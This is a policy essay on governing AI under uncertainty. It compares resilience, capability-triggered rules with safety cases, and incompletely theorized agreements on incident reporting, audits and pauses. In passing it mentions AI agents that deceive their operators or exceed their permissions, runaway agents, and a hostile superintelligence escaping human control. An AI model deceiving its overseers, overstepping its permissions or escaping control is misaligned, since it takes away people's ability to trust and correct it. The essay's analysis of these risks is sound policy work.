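The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a different lesson from uncertainty in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, letting only a few approved companies hold powerful models would give those companies a great deal of power, and a fault in one model could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover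 from harm. Many of the measures they propose, such as accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for the people who defend computer systems, would help whichever forecast is right.

An electricity company that can restart its grid by hand is better protected against blackouts caused by criminals, runaway AI agents or storms. If this preparation halves the damage from a blackout, it halves the expected loss whether the chance of a blackout is 1 per cent a year or 20 per cent. That chance still affects whether the preparation is worth its price, but storms alone may justify much of the price, so the company can decide without settling how likely AI is to cause a blackout.

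In their October 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say the computer security profession is badly prepared for large disasters. Its specialists do not routinely model catastrophic failures, as specialists in pandemics and finance do. Lloyd's of London warned that losses from cyberattacks could greatly exceed what the insurance market could absorb, and by 2022 it was refusing to insure against severe attacks backed by states. Politicians have little to gain from correcting this lack of preparation. Many people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but in Gallup's polls only about half a per cent name AI or computers as the most important issue.

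The main objection is that some harms leave nobody to recover. A family can regain its benefits and a city can restore its power. Deaths in a pandemic are permanent, but a good health service reduces their number and the survivors rebuild. Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war might kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. Stored food and a working government would help the survivors of that war enormously, but would be useless after extinction.

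A hostile superintelligence is the hardest case, because by assumption it would defeat any attempt at recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption and think warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong. If the warnings are right, backup systems would still help in the smaller disasters that came first, but not in the one that caused extinction.

The 2025 essay acknowledges that some measures for helping people recover could also make a superintelligence harder to control. Freely available models let hospitals and small countries defend themselves without relying on a few American companies, but once a model is published, no one can withdraw its abilities. People who agree that resilience is valuable can therefore disagree about whether companies should publish their models.

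### Rules that wait for a measurement

Legislators can also decide today what a developer must do if a model is later found to have a certain ability. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict duties would apply soon if AI advanced quickly and would relax if it didn't, so politicians who disagreed about the pace could vote for the same law. Until the laws were ready, companies would make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if tests found particular dangerous abilities.

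They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. A developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its plans keep the risk within acceptable limits. A safety case is easy to make for a weak system, so a sceptic who expects AI to stay weak has little reason to object.

All of this depends on good tests. Bengio and colleagues accept that current tests can't reliably rule out a dangerous ability, so they recommend large safety margins. Suppose better tools added after testing could quadruple the length of task a model can complete. The threshold would then have to be a quarter of the dangerous level. If time horizons double every four months, the duties would begin eight months sooner than without the margin, and if the doubling takes seven months, they would begin 14 months sooner. Developers would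 sometimes be right to complain that a safe model was being treated as dangerous.

It is also unclear what to measure. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants an expert agency to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He gives no figures, but he welcomes OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a step towards a common measure. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in scaling laws, so developers could forecast fairly well whether a model would pass a perplexity threshold, but they would learn little from it about any one skill, such as breaking into a bank.

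A rule can come too late even if the test is good. Suppose a legislature needs 24 months to pass a rule and set up an agency to enforce it. In that time, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. To be ready for agents that can do a month's work, or about 160 hours, legislators would have to start when the horizon was about 15 hours at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they would have to start when it was only two and a half hours, and few of them would see that as a reason to hurry.

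Most of that delay disappears if the law is already in force, because only the testing takes time. During two months of tests, the horizon would grow by 22 per cent at the slower rate and 41 per cent at the faster. This is a strong reason to pass conditional rules before anyone needs them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. In September he suggested that companies agree on voluntary standards while waiting for laws, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

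Officials can move faster when they already have the legal powers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer restricted versions. Within a single summer, the US government used export law to restrict models because of what they could do.

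Companies changed their commitments a good deal in 2026, which shows why conditional promises need an outside enforcer. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators the same access as an employee. By December, Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither had fully kept the promise, partly because the companies had trade secrets to protect. He also notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Amodei describes the 14-day wait and the delayed training as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them at any time. A company under pressure from rivals has the most reason to rewrite a condition when one of its models is about to meet it.

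A threshold that applied only at release would also not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. Amodei's outline for a law would require an assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed another of Sunstein's ideas, the "incompletely theorized agreement", to help the short-term and long-term camps work together. People reach such an agreement when they agree on what to do but disagree about why. It is useful when action is needed but the underlying dispute won't be settled soon. For example, the governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from.

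Stix and Maas argue that experts have more influence when they present a common front. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems agreed closely on concrete goals, and their campaign helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003, which turned their subject into a caricature. Two examples can't show that unity made the difference, since the opponents of anti-missile systems may also have had better arguments or better luck. Still, a minister who hears two groups of experts attack each other will plausibly listen to neither.

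Incident reporting is probably the easiest policy to agree on. A campaigner for welfare claimants wants a record of wrong decisions, a researcher who fears a takeover wants to know when agents deceive their operators, and a sceptic wants evidence instead of speculation. All three can support a law that makes companies report serious accidents, but they would disagree about what counts as serious. If only deaths or heavy losses counted, OpenAI might not have had to report the July break-in, which did little economic damage. A law that covered only agents exceeding their permissions would miss a benefits program that worked as its designers intended but wronged thousands of families.

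Much the same people support outside audits, but they start to disagree sooner. They disagree about whether auditors should look for bias or for dangerous capabilities, and about what should happen after a bad result. In Amodei's outline, regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. Mowshowitz supports the idea but worries that companies could satisfy the auditors without becoming safer. Altman and Greg Brockman's rival plan for OpenAI relies on standards that companies agree among themselves, and Diario TI reports that it gives government no specific role.

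People agree least about pausing training. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the July letter called for neither a stop nor a pause. That omission probably won the letter many of its signatures. Bans can still unite people who otherwise have little in common. The Center for AI Safety, for example, described the supporters of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a moratorium on superintelligence as a bipartisan coalition.

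But the supporters of a pause would eventually have to decide when to end it. The institute set conditions for lifting its ban, but Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). People who worry mainly about the power of a few companies might want different owners before training resumed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Stix and Maas warned that agreements without shared reasons can break down suddenly when circumstances change, and ending a pause would be such a change.

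Stix and Maas warn against agreeing on a principle too vague to put into practice. "Pace the frontier" is almost that vague. Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed it, but Amodei and Altman have since published different accounts of who should set the pace, and Musk hasn't said. Stix and Maas advise people to agree on something specific, such as a certificate that a product has passed named tests. Specific terms are harder to agree on, but people can check whether they have been kept.

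### What the disagreement turns on

The four approaches disagree mostly about whether people could recover from the harm, what would be lost by a delay, and whether tests would give warning in time. The answers differ between uses of AI, as these rough judgements show.

| Case | Could people recover? | Cost of delay | Would tests give warning? | Approach that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare program that may wrongly stop benefits | Mostly, through appeals and repayment | Low, since staff can decide claims by hand | Yes, a trial on old cases would reveal errors | An audit before use, which all sides can support |
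| AI tools that find flaws in power-grid software | Yes, if staff can restart the grid | High, since defenders need the tools too | Partly | Resilience |
| Publishing the weights of a model with biological skills | No | Modest, since the developer can sell access meanwhile | Partly, since users can add skills later | Precaution, or a threshold with a wide margin |
| AI that designs its successors without human help | Disputed | High if rivals continue | Disputed | Disputed |

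Nobody needs a forecast of AGI to deal with the first three cases. A single policy for "unpredictable AI" would handle at least one of them badly. Delaying the tools that find software flaws by a year might leave hospitals and power companies exposed, and a plan to repair harm afterwards would be useless to someone infected with an engineered disease.

The fourth case is different because people disagree about the facts in every column. Casar doubts anyone could control such a system, so he wants none built. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it would escape human control in the way the pessimists fear. Amodei believes companies can build it safely, given enough time and the right rules, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei hasn't explained how he would find out whether it can be built safely.
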